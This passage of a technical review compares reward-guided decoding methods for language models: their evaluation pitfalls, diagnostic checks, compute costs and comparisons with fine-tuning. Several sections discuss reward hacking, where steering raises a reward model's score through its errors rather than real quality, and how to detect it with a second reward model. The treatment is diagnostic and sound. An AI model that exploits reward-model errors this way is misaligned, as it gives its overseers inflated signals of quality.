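Because divergence cannot tell useful changes from harmful ones, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, count the unnecessary changes separately. Their decoder blocks any token after which the estimated chance of a safe answer is below a threshold c, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens alone. An unnecessary intervention is one that alters an answer that would have been safe anyway. With an exact value function, and a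 chance p of a safe answer that is the same for every prompt, the share of safe answers altered is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

If p is 0.9, the limit is 11 per cent at c = 0.5 and 3 per cent at c = 0.2. The guarantee no longer holds with a learned value function, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from held-out safe answers. A builder can run a similar check on any decoder by counting how often steering spoils answers that were already good.

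To judge quality more broadly, researchers ask a stronger model to compare pairs of answers. Khanov and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10, and randomised the order to avoid favouring the first. The instructions to GPT-4 list level of detail among the criteria, which may favour longer answers.

Many papers add wins and ties together, which raises both methods' scores. Rashid and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare PARGS with ARGS on HH-RLHF and found that PARGS won 49 per cent of the comparisons and tied 11 per cent. Adding the ties gives PARGS 60 per cent and ARGS 51 per cent.

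Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rates match how researchers train and evaluate reward models more closely than expected reward does. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse each answer is, so a decoder that slightly improves 60 of 100 answers and ruins the other 40 still wins 60 per cent of the time. Win rates are also imprecise in small samples. Near 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 3 with 300.

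The other measures are proxies for human comparison, but human comparisons usually have very small samples. In the 20 human evaluations of PARGS against ARGS on UltraFeedback prompts, half were ties, while GPT-4 judged PARGS better in 42 per cent of comparisons, tied in 23 per cent and worse in 35 per cent. Both the human evaluators and GPT-4 gave PARGS more wins than losses. Their results for PARGS against CD were similar to each other.

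### Scoring with the reward that did the steering

Khanov and colleagues measured the average reward of ARGS with the same reward model that steered it. A reward is part real quality and part error, and steering raises both. Suppose, for example, that quality and error vary independently among the frozen model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that best-of-16 picks the answer with the highest total. The average reward rises by 2.5 points, of which only 1.25 is quality. Under a second reward model with unrelated errors, the average gain would be 1.25, or 1.9 if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

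With less convenient errors, quality can fall while the steering reward keeps rising, as in the example with the junk token.

In the ARGS results, the reward model and GPT-4 disagree somewhat. Greedy decoding has the highest average reward of the four unsteered methods (5.73) and nucleus sampling the lowest (5.12), so ARGS should beat nucleus sampling more easily. But in GPT-4's comparisons, ARGS won or tied 64 per cent of the time against greedy decoding and only 55 per cent against nucleus sampling, a gap of a little over two standard errors. Different numbers of ties could explain some of the gap, but the reward model may also overrate greedy text.

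Rashid and colleagues' tests of PARGS reduce this risk by using a separate judge, which was trained on finished answers and so won't necessarily make the same errors as the scorer on prefixes.

Two reward models can also disagree simply because they were trained on different people's choices. Wang, Lin and colleagues had a Qwen3 model write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and ranked the answers with three public reward models. UltraRM-13B ordered 40 per cent of the answer pairs differently from a Skywork model based on Qwen, and the two chose the same best answer for only 20 per cent of the prompts. With a Skywork model based on Llama, the figures were 31 and 36 per cent. Random rankings would give 50 and 10 per cent. A fall in the second model's score is therefore evidence of reward hacking only if the two models mostly agree about unsteered answers.

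### A failure in full: CD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Wang, Lin and colleagues omitted CD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, from their main results because CD did not beat the unsteered model. An appendix describes what they tried on HH-RLHF.

They drew ten answers to each of 10,000 training prompts from the frozen model and scored them with the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They then trained a value network to predict the rewards from the frozen model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally at each position. Finally, they generated answers to 1,000 test prompts with greedy decoding and measured the average reward for a range of weights.

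| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Reward dropped noticeably even at small weights, and quickly as λ rose |
| UltraRM, with the same answers rescored and the value network retrained | More stable, but the best gain was 0.06 and the reward did not rise steadily even at small weights |
| UltraRM, with twice as much training data | No improvement |
| Other learning rates and network designs, including the one that worked with Qwen3-8B | No meaningful improvement |

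The paper describes the doubling as from 10,000 to 20,000 prompt-answer pairs, but ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts make 100,000 pairs, so the size of the training set is unclear. The researchers call the gain of 0.06 indistinguishable from noise, yet elsewhere they count an equal gap between shaped and plain ARGS under UltraRM as an advantage for shaping.

Other runs suggest that neither the frozen model nor the code was the sole cause of the failure. ARGS raised the same Llama model's average reward on the same dataset, and CD raised Qwen3-8B's average reward with a value network trained on Qwen's own answers.

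Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the value network gave no meaningful estimate of the final reward, and they call this a fundamental limitation of controlled decoding in this setting. They inferred this from the reward of the steered text and did not directly compare the network's predictions with the rewards of held-out answers.

That inference would be stronger if the decoder had sampled its tokens. With sampling, the slope of the average reward at λ = 0 equals the average covariance between the scores and the true values at each step, summed over the steps of the answer. Accurate scores make the slope positive and uninformative scores make it zero, so a fall in reward at very small λ would mean that the scores tend to be higher where the true values are lower.

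Greedy decoding removes this guarantee. Scores that are pure noise can lower the reward by replacing likely tokens with unlikely ones, and even an exact value function can lower it. Suppose the frozen model starts an answer with token A 55 per cent of the time and token B 45 per cent. After A it writes an ending worth 2 with probability 0.6 and one worth −3 with probability 0.4, so the value of A is 0. After B the reward is always 0.5. Unsteered greedy decoding picks A and then the better ending, and earns 2. Greedy CD switches to B once λ passes 0.4 and earns 0.5.

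The same greedy rule worked on Qwen3-8B, so a poor value network is still the most likely explanation, though it is less clear why the network was poor. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the test prompts led Llama to write answers unlike those in the training data. But the training and test prompts both came from HH-RLHF, and that dataset caused no similar problem for Qwen. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) points out that a value function trained only on the frozen model's answers learns from a narrow range of text. That could explain why the results got worse as λ grew and the text moved out of that range, but not why the reward dropped when λ was small.

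Another possibility is that the signal was too weak. Wang, Lin and colleagues note that the rewards of finished answers varied little. Differences in value between single tokens would be smaller still, and the network's errors could be larger than these differences. If Llama's ten answers to each prompt had more similar rewards than Qwen's, that would fit this explanation. This can be checked with the existing training data.

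Steering one token at a time may also have contributed. The code came partly from *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which steers Gemma-2-2b-it block by block. Mudgal and colleagues found that CD's scorers helped little when they steered single tokens.

Calling this a fundamental limitation of CD therefore overstates the evidence. CD-Q did best among the token-level methods that Chittepu and colleagues tested on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The contrast with ARGS is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same Skywork model steered ARGS and scored its answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues also scored those answers with another reward model, but gave no score for the unsteered answers for comparison.

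### An order of checks

The order of tests below is based on these experiments as a whole and is not a published protocol. The frozen model and the scorer come first because a weight sweep is hard to interpret if either one might be faulty.

| Check | Result | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsteered baseline | Answers are already incoherent or off task | Base model |
| 2. Scorer on held-out prefixes | Scores do not rank continuations of the same prompt | Scorer |
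| 3. Sweep of the reward weight | Quality rises, then falls | Weight |
| | Quality falls from the smallest weights | Scorer |
| 4. Second reward model | The steering reward rises but the second never does | Reward |
| | The two part only at high weights | Weight |
| 5. Best-of-K with the same reward | It improves the second score, but token-level steering does not | Scorer |
| | It raises only the steering reward | Reward |
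| | Even the best of many samples is poor | Base model |
| 6. Reading the outputs | Stray tokens or loops appear only with steering | Weight or scorer |
| | Answers are fluent but padded, flattering or evasive | Reward |

The baseline should use the same prompts, length limit and decoding rule as the steered runs. Greedy ARGS, for example, shows a gain of 1.14 over greedy decoding but 1.76 over nucleus sampling. At λ = 0, a steered decoder that selects greedily from a top-k shortlist should reproduce the baseline word for word, so any difference means the code has a bug.

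A builder can check the scorer against sampled completions, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives as a way to estimate a prefix's value when learned values are unreliable. The builder can take prefixes of held-out answers, have the frozen model finish each one 16 times, and compare the average reward with the scorer's prediction. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of 0.5. That is precise enough to compare many pairs of blocks, but two tokens whose values differ by 0.1 would need about 800 completions each just to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.1.

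The test is therefore most practical on blocks of 16 to 32 tokens, with the comparison made separately for each prompt. Quamar and colleagues measured a similar correlation block by block, but they compared partial scores with the reward of a single finished answer. A scorer that does well on the training prompts but badly on held-out ones has overfitted, and more varied training prompts may fix this. If the scorer ranks blocks well but token-level steering still fails, the builder should steer by block.

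The sweep should start well below the weight λ that a builder expects to use, because small weights make it easiest to see whether the scores point in the right direction. Einbinder and colleagues show that if no score is wrong by more than η, a decoder that samples misplaces at most a share tanh(λη/2) of the next token's probability. For errors of up to 0.5, this bound is 2.5 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 36 per cent at λ = 1.5.

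Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on Reddit summaries at several values of the reward weight λ. With a shortlist of 10 tokens, the average reward rose from −0.02 at λ = 0.5 to 3.35 at 1 and 3.88 at both 1.5 and 2, then fell to 2.65 at 2.5, as expected from a working scorer. With 15 tokens, it was only 1.04 at λ = 1 and was still rising at 2.5, so a builder should vary λ and the shortlist size together. The best weight also depends on the scorer. Wang, Lin and colleagues settled on 0.5 for ARGS and 1.5 for CD, and suggest that ARGS needs a smaller weight because its scores for unfinished text are noisier.

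The second reward model should score the answers from every weight in the sweep. If its score peaks and then declines while the steering reward keeps rising, the weight at the peak is an estimate of what Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. If both scores fall, the builder is over-steering, and a different reward would not help.

Best-of-K scores only finished answers, so it tests the reward separately from the prefix scorer. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, best-of-10 had an average reward of 0.17 on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, against −0.88 for PARGS, and 1.15 on UltraFeedback with Zephyr-7B, against 0.21. Both frozen models could therefore write much higher-scoring answers than token-level steering found. On summaries the scores were close, at 2.36 for PARGS and 2.2 for best-of-10.

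K should stay small in this check because large numbers of samples can lead to reward hacking, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also notes. In the Llama case, a first version of the check would have taken almost no extra work, since the training data already held ten scored answers per prompt. The gain in the steering reward from best-of-10 is the average of the highest score for each prompt minus the average of all the scores.

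Reviewers should start by reading the answers that earned the highest reward and those on which the two reward models differ most. Wang, Lin and colleagues print their shaped decoder's answer to a question about how to overdose on medication. It declined and pointed to emergency help, a clear improvement on the unshaped answer. It then said it could offer no further assistance, but followed this with two sentences offering more, both beginning "I can also help you". Reading the answer reveals this contradiction, which a safety score could easily miss.

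Reading the answers can also reveal faults unrelated to the reward. One of the paper's unshaped answers, to a nervous student about to present at a first conference, contains no advice. The model wrote out its plan for answering, starting with "Okay, so I need to help this user", and reached the length limit before the answer began. This fault probably comes from the frozen model, since Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they reply. A builder could check this by looking at the unsteered answer to the same prompt.

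## Running costs, changing the objective and moving to another model

A steered decoder that passes these checks still needs more compute than the frozen model alone, because a second model has to score candidates during generation. The extra compute ranges from a few per cent to many times what the frozen model uses, depending on the size of the scorer, the number of candidates it rates and how much of its earlier computation it can reuse.

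### The cost of one token

Running a model once on its input is called a forward pass. Each token in the pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, which is about 13 billion operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. An unsteered decoder makes one pass per token. Rating k candidates separately adds k passes through the scorer, so

extra computation = k × (scorer's parameters) / (frozen model's parameters),

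measured in multiples of the frozen model's own work. For PARGS with k = 10, Rashid and colleagues estimate that a DeBERTa scorer adds 4.3 times the work of GPT2-large. The same scorer adds only 0.47 times the work of Llama-2-7B, because Llama is about nine times larger.

The formula counts one new token per candidate, which is correct only if the scorer doesn't have to reread the text before it. Deng and Raffel made RAD's scorer one-directional so that a new token doesn't change the activations, the numbers the scorer computed for earlier tokens. RAD stores these activations and processes only the newest token of each candidate. For a 100-token answer with 20 candidates per step, this reduces the number of tokens the scorer processes from 101,000 to 2,000, not counting the prompt. Storing the activations takes memory, which grows with the number of candidates and limits how many answers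 a graphics processor (GPU) can generate at once.

DeBERTa reads text in both directions, so a new token can change the activations of all the earlier ones, and the scorer has to recompute them for each candidate. The PARGS estimate leaves this out. When the prompt and prefix total 100 tokens, the extra work for Llama-2-7B would be about 47 times the frozen model's, not 0.47 times.

| Set-up | Frozen model | Extra computation per token |
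|---|---|---|
| RAD, GPT-2 Small as scorer, 20 candidates | GPT-2 Large | 2.4× |
| RAD, same scorer | LLaMA 65B | 0.03× |
| One-pass scorer as large as the frozen model | any | 1× |
| Best-of-10 | any | 9× |
| Fine-tuned model | any | none |

A small scorer therefore adds almost no relative compute as the frozen model grows, while the relative overhead of best-of-K doesn't fall. PPLM, the 2019 method that modifies the frozen model's activations, also takes four times as much compute as ordinary decoding at both model sizes in Deng and Raffel's comparison, because its extra passes go through the frozen model.

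### Scoring every token in one pass

FaRMA and GenARM avoid the factor k altogether. Their scorers have the same output layer as a language model, so one pass over the prefix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the FaRMA experiments, Rashid and colleagues counted 597 scorer calls per Reddit summary for ARGS and 53 for FaRMA. The average time per summary was 19.4 seconds with existing methods and 2.99 with FaRMA. These are the total times for the two tasks:

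| Method | 100 summaries, Llama-3.2-1B | 50 dialogue answers, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, DPO or PPO | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| FaRMA | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| CD | 29 minutes | 27 minutes |
| PARGS | 31 minutes | 31 minutes |
| ARGS | 32 minutes | 26 minutes |

A FaRMA scorer half the size of the frozen model cut the dialogue time to 3 minutes, but the average reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41, which equals the ARGS score.

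CD's slowness probably comes more from the implementation than from the method. Rashid and colleagues called its scorer once per candidate, whereas Mudgal and colleagues describe a scorer that rates all possible next tokens in one call.

Timings by Xu and colleagues also show how much speed depends on the implementation. With a 7-billion-parameter frozen model and a scorer of the same size, GenARM took 7.28 seconds to write 128 tokens and ARGS took 7.74, although ARGS has to run the scorer on each candidate. ARGS may have kept up by scoring the candidates as one batch, which a GPU can process in parallel. Cascade reward sampling, which redraws short segments until the reward is high enough, took 87 seconds in the same test. In Rashid and colleagues' summary test, cascade reward sampling took 17 minutes, about half as long as ARGS. A stricter reward threshold raised that time to 78 minutes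 and the average reward from 1.73 to 2.60.

Calling the scorer less often also saves computation. The method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* steers only where the entropy of the frozen model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold, because several continuations are plausible at those points. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, choosing where to steer by entropy worked better than choosing by position in the answer, attention patterns or chance. Steering between 20 and 80 per cent of the tokens gave the best balance of reward and computation. If the scorer rates ten candidates and stores its activations, steering a fifth of the tokens would reduce its work from 10 passes per token to 2.8, since it still has to process each skipped token once. Combined with best-of-K, the method needed three to six times fewer passes through the frozen model for the same quality.

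Waiting time also differs between methods. Best-of-K can generate its answers in parallel, but the user sees nothing until all of them are finished. Mudgal and colleagues point out that a blockwise decoder can show its first block after M tokens, which matters for long responses such as essays. Token-level steering can show each token as it is generated.

### How much use pays for fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model costs nothing extra to run, so the cheaper choice depends on how many answers the system will write. If fine-tuning takes F hours of GPU time, training the scorer takes S hours and steering adds e hours to each answer, the two cost the same after

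(F − S) / e answers.

Rashid and colleagues argue that training a reward model takes less compute than DPO or PPO, but the training times in their FaRMA paper don't support this for DPO. On the summary task, the FaRMA scorer trained for 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes, while DPO took 150 minutes on one. On UltraFeedback, FaRMA took 356 GPU-minutes on A100s and DPO took 223. DPO had the advantage of LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, but a builder can use LoRA too.

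In those tests F was smaller than S, so fine-tuning was cheaper from the first answer. Even a free scorer wouldn't have helped for long. FaRMA added about 1.8 seconds to each summary, which uses up DPO's 150 minutes of training after roughly 5,000 summaries. ARGS added about 18 seconds and would reach that point after 500. (This assumes that one GPU writes one summary at a time.)

The frozen models there had 1 to 7 billion parameters, so fine-tuning them takes little compute. Suppose instead that tuning a large model takes 100 GPU-hours, training a small scorer takes 5, and steering adds one GPU-second to each answer. The two approaches then use equal compute after 342,000 answers, which a service writing 10,000 answers a day reaches in 34 days. If the operator replaces the model or changes the objective every week, however, each version writes only 70,000 answers, and steering uses less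 compute. The case for steering therefore depends on the number of answers per version and on how easily a scorer adapts to a new objective or model.

### Combining and reweighting rewards

PPO and DPO build one mixture of objectives into the model's weights, so changing the mixture normally requires another training run. A steered decoder can add up the outputs of several scorers and change how much each one counts from one answer to the next.

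Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing blocks by helpfulness and harmlessness made the answers longer, so they added a length penalty to the score. The answers returned to their normal length, but their win rate over the unsteered model fell. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from the judge favouring longer answers regardless of quality.

CD's value functions for different rewards can be added exactly under any weights, because they predict averages and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This doesn't hold for soft values or FaRMA's best-case scores. Suppose a prefix has two equally likely endings. One is helpful but harmful, with rewards of 1 and −1, and the other is unhelpful but harmless, with rewards of −1 and 1. Each ending has a total reward of 0, and CD's two values add up to 0. FaRMA's two scores are both 1 and add up to 2, even though neither ending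 is both helpful and harmless. At λ = 1, the two soft values add up to 0.87, but the soft value of the combined reward is 0.

GenARM can also use several scorers, each with its own reward weight. Xu and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B with two scorers, one trained on judgements of helpfulness and the other on judgements of harmlessness. They lowered the helpfulness weight from 1 to 0 while raising the harmlessness weight from 0 to 5, and GPT-4 compared the results with the unsteered model's answers on 500 prompts. GenARM gave better combinations of the two qualities than averaging the parameters of separately tuned DPO models. It did about as well as reinforcement learning, which needed a new training run for every mixture.

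One prompt asked how to post tweets that seem to come from the president. A DPO model tuned only for helpfulness suggested using the president's real profile photo, while one tuned only for harmlessness discouraged the idea without offering an alternative. GenARM with equal weights warned about impersonation and suggested a parody account instead.

This flexibility requires more computation, because GenARM needs an extra pass through a scorer for each objective. With two scorers as large as the frozen model, each token takes three times as much computation as in ordinary decoding.

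### A small scorer for a large model

Steering is most economical when the scorer is much smaller than the model it steers. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter GenARM scorer and used it to steer the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2, a family of open models. At 70B, the scorer adds about a tenth to the computation per token, whereas best-of-16 multiplies it by 16. On the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, GenARM beat best-of-16 and ARGS at all three sizes, and at 70B it closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the SFT model and its DPO-tuned version. ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers got longer.

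The judge compared every answer with one from the unsteered 7B model. This is a weak baseline for a 70B model, so the test may not have detected differences among the best answers.

RAD's results suggest that a scorer is harder to reuse on a model with a different vocabulary than on a larger model. Deng and Raffel used the same GPT-2 Small scorer on GPT-2 Large and on LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. At λ = 100, steering cut this rate from 25.7 to 0.5 per cent for GPT-2 Large, but only from 21.5 to 8.1 per cent for LLaMA 65B. The steered rate for LLaMA 7B was similar, at 7.2 per cent, so the size of the frozen model can't explain much of the difference. Deng and Raffel suspect that the cause is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large share one, but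 LLaMA splits the same text differently, which could distort the scores. Deng and Raffel recommend building the scorer from a small model in the same family as the frozen model.

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a workaround for scorers that output token probabilities over a different vocabulary from the frozen model's. It converts the scorer's likeliest tokens back into text, maps the text to the frozen model's vocabulary and adds the mapped scores to the frozen model's logits. The mapping is inexact when one vocabulary has a single token for a word and the other has two. Methods that rate whole blocks avoid most of this problem, because a block usually contains many complete words.

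### Moving a scorer to a new frozen model

An operator who replaces the frozen model can avoid retraining the scorer if it also works with the new model. Rashid and colleagues argue that CD's scorer doesn't, because its value function predicts the average reward when one particular model finishes the answer. A new model finishes answers differently, so in their view CD needs new completions and new training for each new model.

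Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q scorers for PaLM 2-XXS and used them, without retraining, to steer two larger models, PaLM 2-S for answer length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases CD-Q did as well as best-of-K, the strongest alternative.

They also reused a scorer with a DPO-tuned version of the original model. When each block was chosen from 8 samples, the tuned model matched or slightly beat the untuned model with 32, at the same total divergence.

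A value function is defined for a particular model, but a decoder uses only the differences in value between candidates. If the new model earns half a point more reward than the old one from every candidate, the old scorer's differences are still correct. The old scorer misleads the decoder when the new model succeeds from openings where the old one failed. Suppose a small model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time with an ambitious method and 40 per cent with a simple one, while a larger model solves it 80 per cent of the time with the ambitious method and 50 per cent with the simple one. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and λ = 3, the small model's value function multiplies the odds of the simple method by about 2.5, while the larger model's own value function would favour the ambitious method by the same factor.

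The PaLM 2 tests favoured reuse because the models came from one family, and answer length and conversational tone probably depend less on a model's ability than mathematics does. The tests show that CD's scorer can still work after a change of model, but not that it would on harder tasks.

PARGS is more portable because it trains without the frozen model. But its scores reflect how the writers of its training pairs usually finished their texts, which may differ from how any frozen model would finish them, including the first one it steers. On present evidence, it makes sense to try an existing CD scorer on the new model before training another. Repeating the earlier check on held-out prefixes with the new model's completions would show whether the scorer needs retraining.

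### Steering models that read images

The same trade-offs appear in models that take images as well as text. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, steered image descriptions with two scorers. One, trained on preference pairs, penalises descriptions of objects that aren't in the picture. The other uses an object detector to estimate how many of the picture's objects the description mentions. The decoder draws 30 versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest weighted total of the two scores.

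On photographs from the COCO collection, LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave these results:

| Weight on avoiding invented objects | Mentioned objects not in the picture | Objects in the picture that it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, greedy | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

A weight of 0.25 halved the number of invented objects without losing real ones. At a weight of 0, the model invented more objects than it did without steering, because the second scorer counts the objects found and doesn't subtract for false ones. The best weight was different on another benchmark, whose pictures contained about half as many objects, so a user who moves to new pictures may have to set it again.

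Training the first scorer took about 9 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Describing a picture took 14.8 seconds instead of 1.35. The time grew only 11-fold while the amount of text grew about 30-fold, because the GPU wrote the versions in parallel. Choosing each sentence from five versions left fewer invented objects in the description than choosing among 30 complete descriptions.

Mañas and colleagues then used both scorers, without retraining, on Llama-3.2-Vision with 11 billion parameters and SmolVLM-2 with 2.2 billion. With all the weight on avoiding invented objects, the share of invented objects fell from 5.8 to 4.4 per cent on Llama-3.2-Vision and from 6.1 to 4.3 per cent on SmolVLM-2. These scorers rate a description against the picture and don't predict how a particular model will continue it, so their success on new models doesn't answer the objection to CD's value function.

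## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Steering avoids retraining the model, but this matters little if a fine-tuned model writes much better answers. Several papers report that controlled decoding matches or beats fine-tuning, but in most of them the steered model had already received some fine-tuning.

### What decoding replaced

In the main ARGS tests, decoding replaced only preference optimisation, because Khanov and colleagues steered a LLaMA-7B model that had already been through SFT. Xu and colleagues used the same model to compare GenARM with DPO. In the PARGS summarisation test, Rashid and colleagues steered a GPT2-large model already fine-tuned with SFT on Reddit posts and their summaries. These papers therefore compare SFT plus decoding with SFT plus preference optimisation.

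It is less clear which model the PARGS dialogue test started from. The paper names the frozen model as Llama-2-7B, but its DPO model started from a checkpoint that, going by its name, is the ARGS project's LLaMA-7B after SFT. The comparison was even if both methods started from that checkpoint, but if the frozen model was plain Llama-2-7B, the DPO model had an extra round of training.

### Models that have had no fine-tuning

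The ARGS tests on plain LLaMA-7B allow a direct comparison between steering and SFT. These are the average rewards:

| LLaMA-7B | Greedy decoding | ARGS, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.98 | 5.03 |
| After SFT | 5.73 | 6.87 |

SFT alone raised the reward by 1.75 and steering alone by 1.05. Together they raised it by 2.89, close to the sum of the separate gains (2.80). Steering alone did not replace SFT, as it scored 0.70 lower. The real gap is probably larger, because the reward model used to steer ARGS also scored the answers. Its errors may have inflated the ARGS scores, whereas SFT never optimised against it.

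Wang and colleagues tested reward-only decoding more widely. Their method, Energy-Based Decoding (EBD), edits a finished answer instead of steering each token:

1. Draw four answers from the frozen model, score them with a reward model and keep the best.
2. Divide the current answer into 12 blocks, pick one of the block boundaries at random, keep the text before it and let the frozen model write a new ending.
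3. If the new answer scores higher, keep it. If it scores lower, keep it with probability exp(λ × the difference in score), and otherwise return to the old answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the method has tried 12 new endings.

The scores are in standard deviations of the rewards of the first four answers, and λ is 3.5. An answer 0.3 standard deviations worse than the current one replaces it 35 per cent of the time, and an answer one standard deviation worse replaces it 3 per cent of the time.

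Step 3 applies the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a general recipe for sampling from a distribution whose normalising sum is out of reach. For a current answer y and a proposed answer y′, it accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [p*(y′) / p*(y)] × [Q(y | y′) / Q(y′ | y)]),

where Q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ from y. The second ratio corrects for a procedure that proposes some answers more readily than others.

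Let s be the text before the cut. Both answers begin with s, so p(s) and Z cancel from the first ratio, which leaves

p(ending of y′ | s) · exp(λ · r(y′)) / [p(ending of y | s) · exp(λ · r(y))].

The frozen model also generates the proposals, so the second ratio is p(ending of y | s) / p(ending of y′ | s). When we multiply the two ratios, the frozen model's probabilities cancel and only exp(λ · [r(y′) − r(y)]) remains. The frozen model already proposes probable endings more often, so including their probability in step 3 would count it twice.

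The cancellation is exact only if the procedure is equally likely to pick the same cut from either answer. Wang and colleagues state this condition, but their block size depends on the length of the current answer. A 120-token answer has a boundary at every tenth token, and an 84-token answer has one at every seventh. A cut after token 50 can therefore lead from the first answer to the second, but not back. The decoder also stops after 12 steps, so its output only approximates the target p*.

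Wang and colleagues tested EBD on five models straight from pre-training. Each cell gives the score without EBD, then with it. The first three score columns are percentages of correct answers, and the last is the AlpacaEval 2.0 score for following instructions.

| Frozen model | GPQA (science) | Math500 | HumanEval (Python) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.2 / 23.7 | 1.6 / 4.2 | 29.9 / 50.6 | 1.5 / 3.9 |
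| Mistral-7B | 16.7 / 24.1 | 1.0 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 23.2 | 2.2 / 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 / 32.8 | 55.8 / 72.0 | 41.5 / 62.2 | 8.6 / 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.3 / 41.4 | 69.0 / 79.2 | 59.8 / 68.9 | 8.8 / 44.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 30.3 / 34.3 | 36.6 / 70.4 | 31.7 / 56.7 | 14.6 / 28.2 |

Steering raised every score, some by a large amount. But it brought Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B only up to about 25 per cent on GPQA, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Those two models also stayed below 5 per cent on mathematics. The models that gained a lot in mathematics could already solve a good share of the problems.

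Some of the gains did not need a reward. Wang and colleagues also ran power sampling, which redraws parts of an answer to sample from a sharpened version of the frozen model's own distribution. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 79.2 per cent, the same as EBD. But on the open-ended tasks, conversation and writing, power sampling lowered the scores of all five models, while EBD raised them.

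The code results depend on the reward model. The table uses one with 0.6 billion parameters. With reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B-Base scored between 59.7 and 61.0 per cent on HumanEval, practically the same as without steering. Larger reward models should judge code at least as well, so part of the table's 9-point gain may be luck.

The study also lacks an important baseline, best-of-10 with the same reward model, which would generate about as much text as the four full answers and 12 new endings. Wang and colleagues argue that drawing independent answers is inefficient when most of them merely continue the prompt, but they compare EBD only with direct decoding and power sampling.

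In the earlier mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B gained much more from EBD steering after SFT on a general instruction dataset than before it. A second SFT dataset, with 10,000 examples of mathematics, code, science and general instructions, gave the same pattern. After training on it, the model solved 4.6 per cent of the problems without steering and 15.0 per cent with steering. On this task, neither method did much by itself, but each made the other more effective.

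On HumanEval the steered model scored 47.6 per cent without SFT, and 45.9 and 45.5 per cent with the two SFT datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT suppresses patterns that the pre-trained model needs for code. But the larger fall, 2.1 points, is only three or four of HumanEval's 164 problems. Another table in the paper gives 50.6 per cent for what appears to be the same test without SFT, and that 3-point discrepancy is larger than the decline attributed to SFT.

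Wang and colleagues also asked whether steering makes a pre-trained model behave like its fine-tuned counterpart. They recorded whether each model answered each of 1,000 questions correctly and correlated the two sets of results. Steering raised the average correlation across five model pairs from 0.26 to 0.39. Some of this rise would come from higher accuracy alone, since a model that gets almost every question wrong can't correlate strongly with one that gets many right.

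### PPO and DPO on small models

Both sides use SFT, so the comparison is only between decoding and preference optimisation. Khanov and colleagues made this comparison on the Reddit questions in SHP. Their frozen model was Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT-1.3b after SFT.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
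| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

GPT-4 rated ARGS as good as or better than PPO in 72 per cent of comparisons, a figure that combines wins and ties.

The test favours ARGS in two ways. First, the reward model that steered ARGS also trained PPO and scored all three methods, whereas DPO learned directly from pairs of answers without it. Second, Khanov and colleagues chose the ARGS reward weight for its average reward on validation prompts, but used a software library's default settings for PPO. The DPO model also looks poorly trained, since its diversity of 0.096 means that, on average, fewer than half of the short word sequences in an answer were distinct.

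A later result suggests that a better DPO model would have beaten ARGS. Xu and colleagues trained one from the LLaMA-7B SFT model and had GPT-4 compare it with ARGS on 300 HH-RLHF prompts. DPO won 71 per cent of the comparisons and ARGS won 24 per cent.

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with fine-tuning on three tasks. The table shows the average reward over 100 samples, as scored by a reward model trained on finished answers.

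| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT2-large | HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| CD | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
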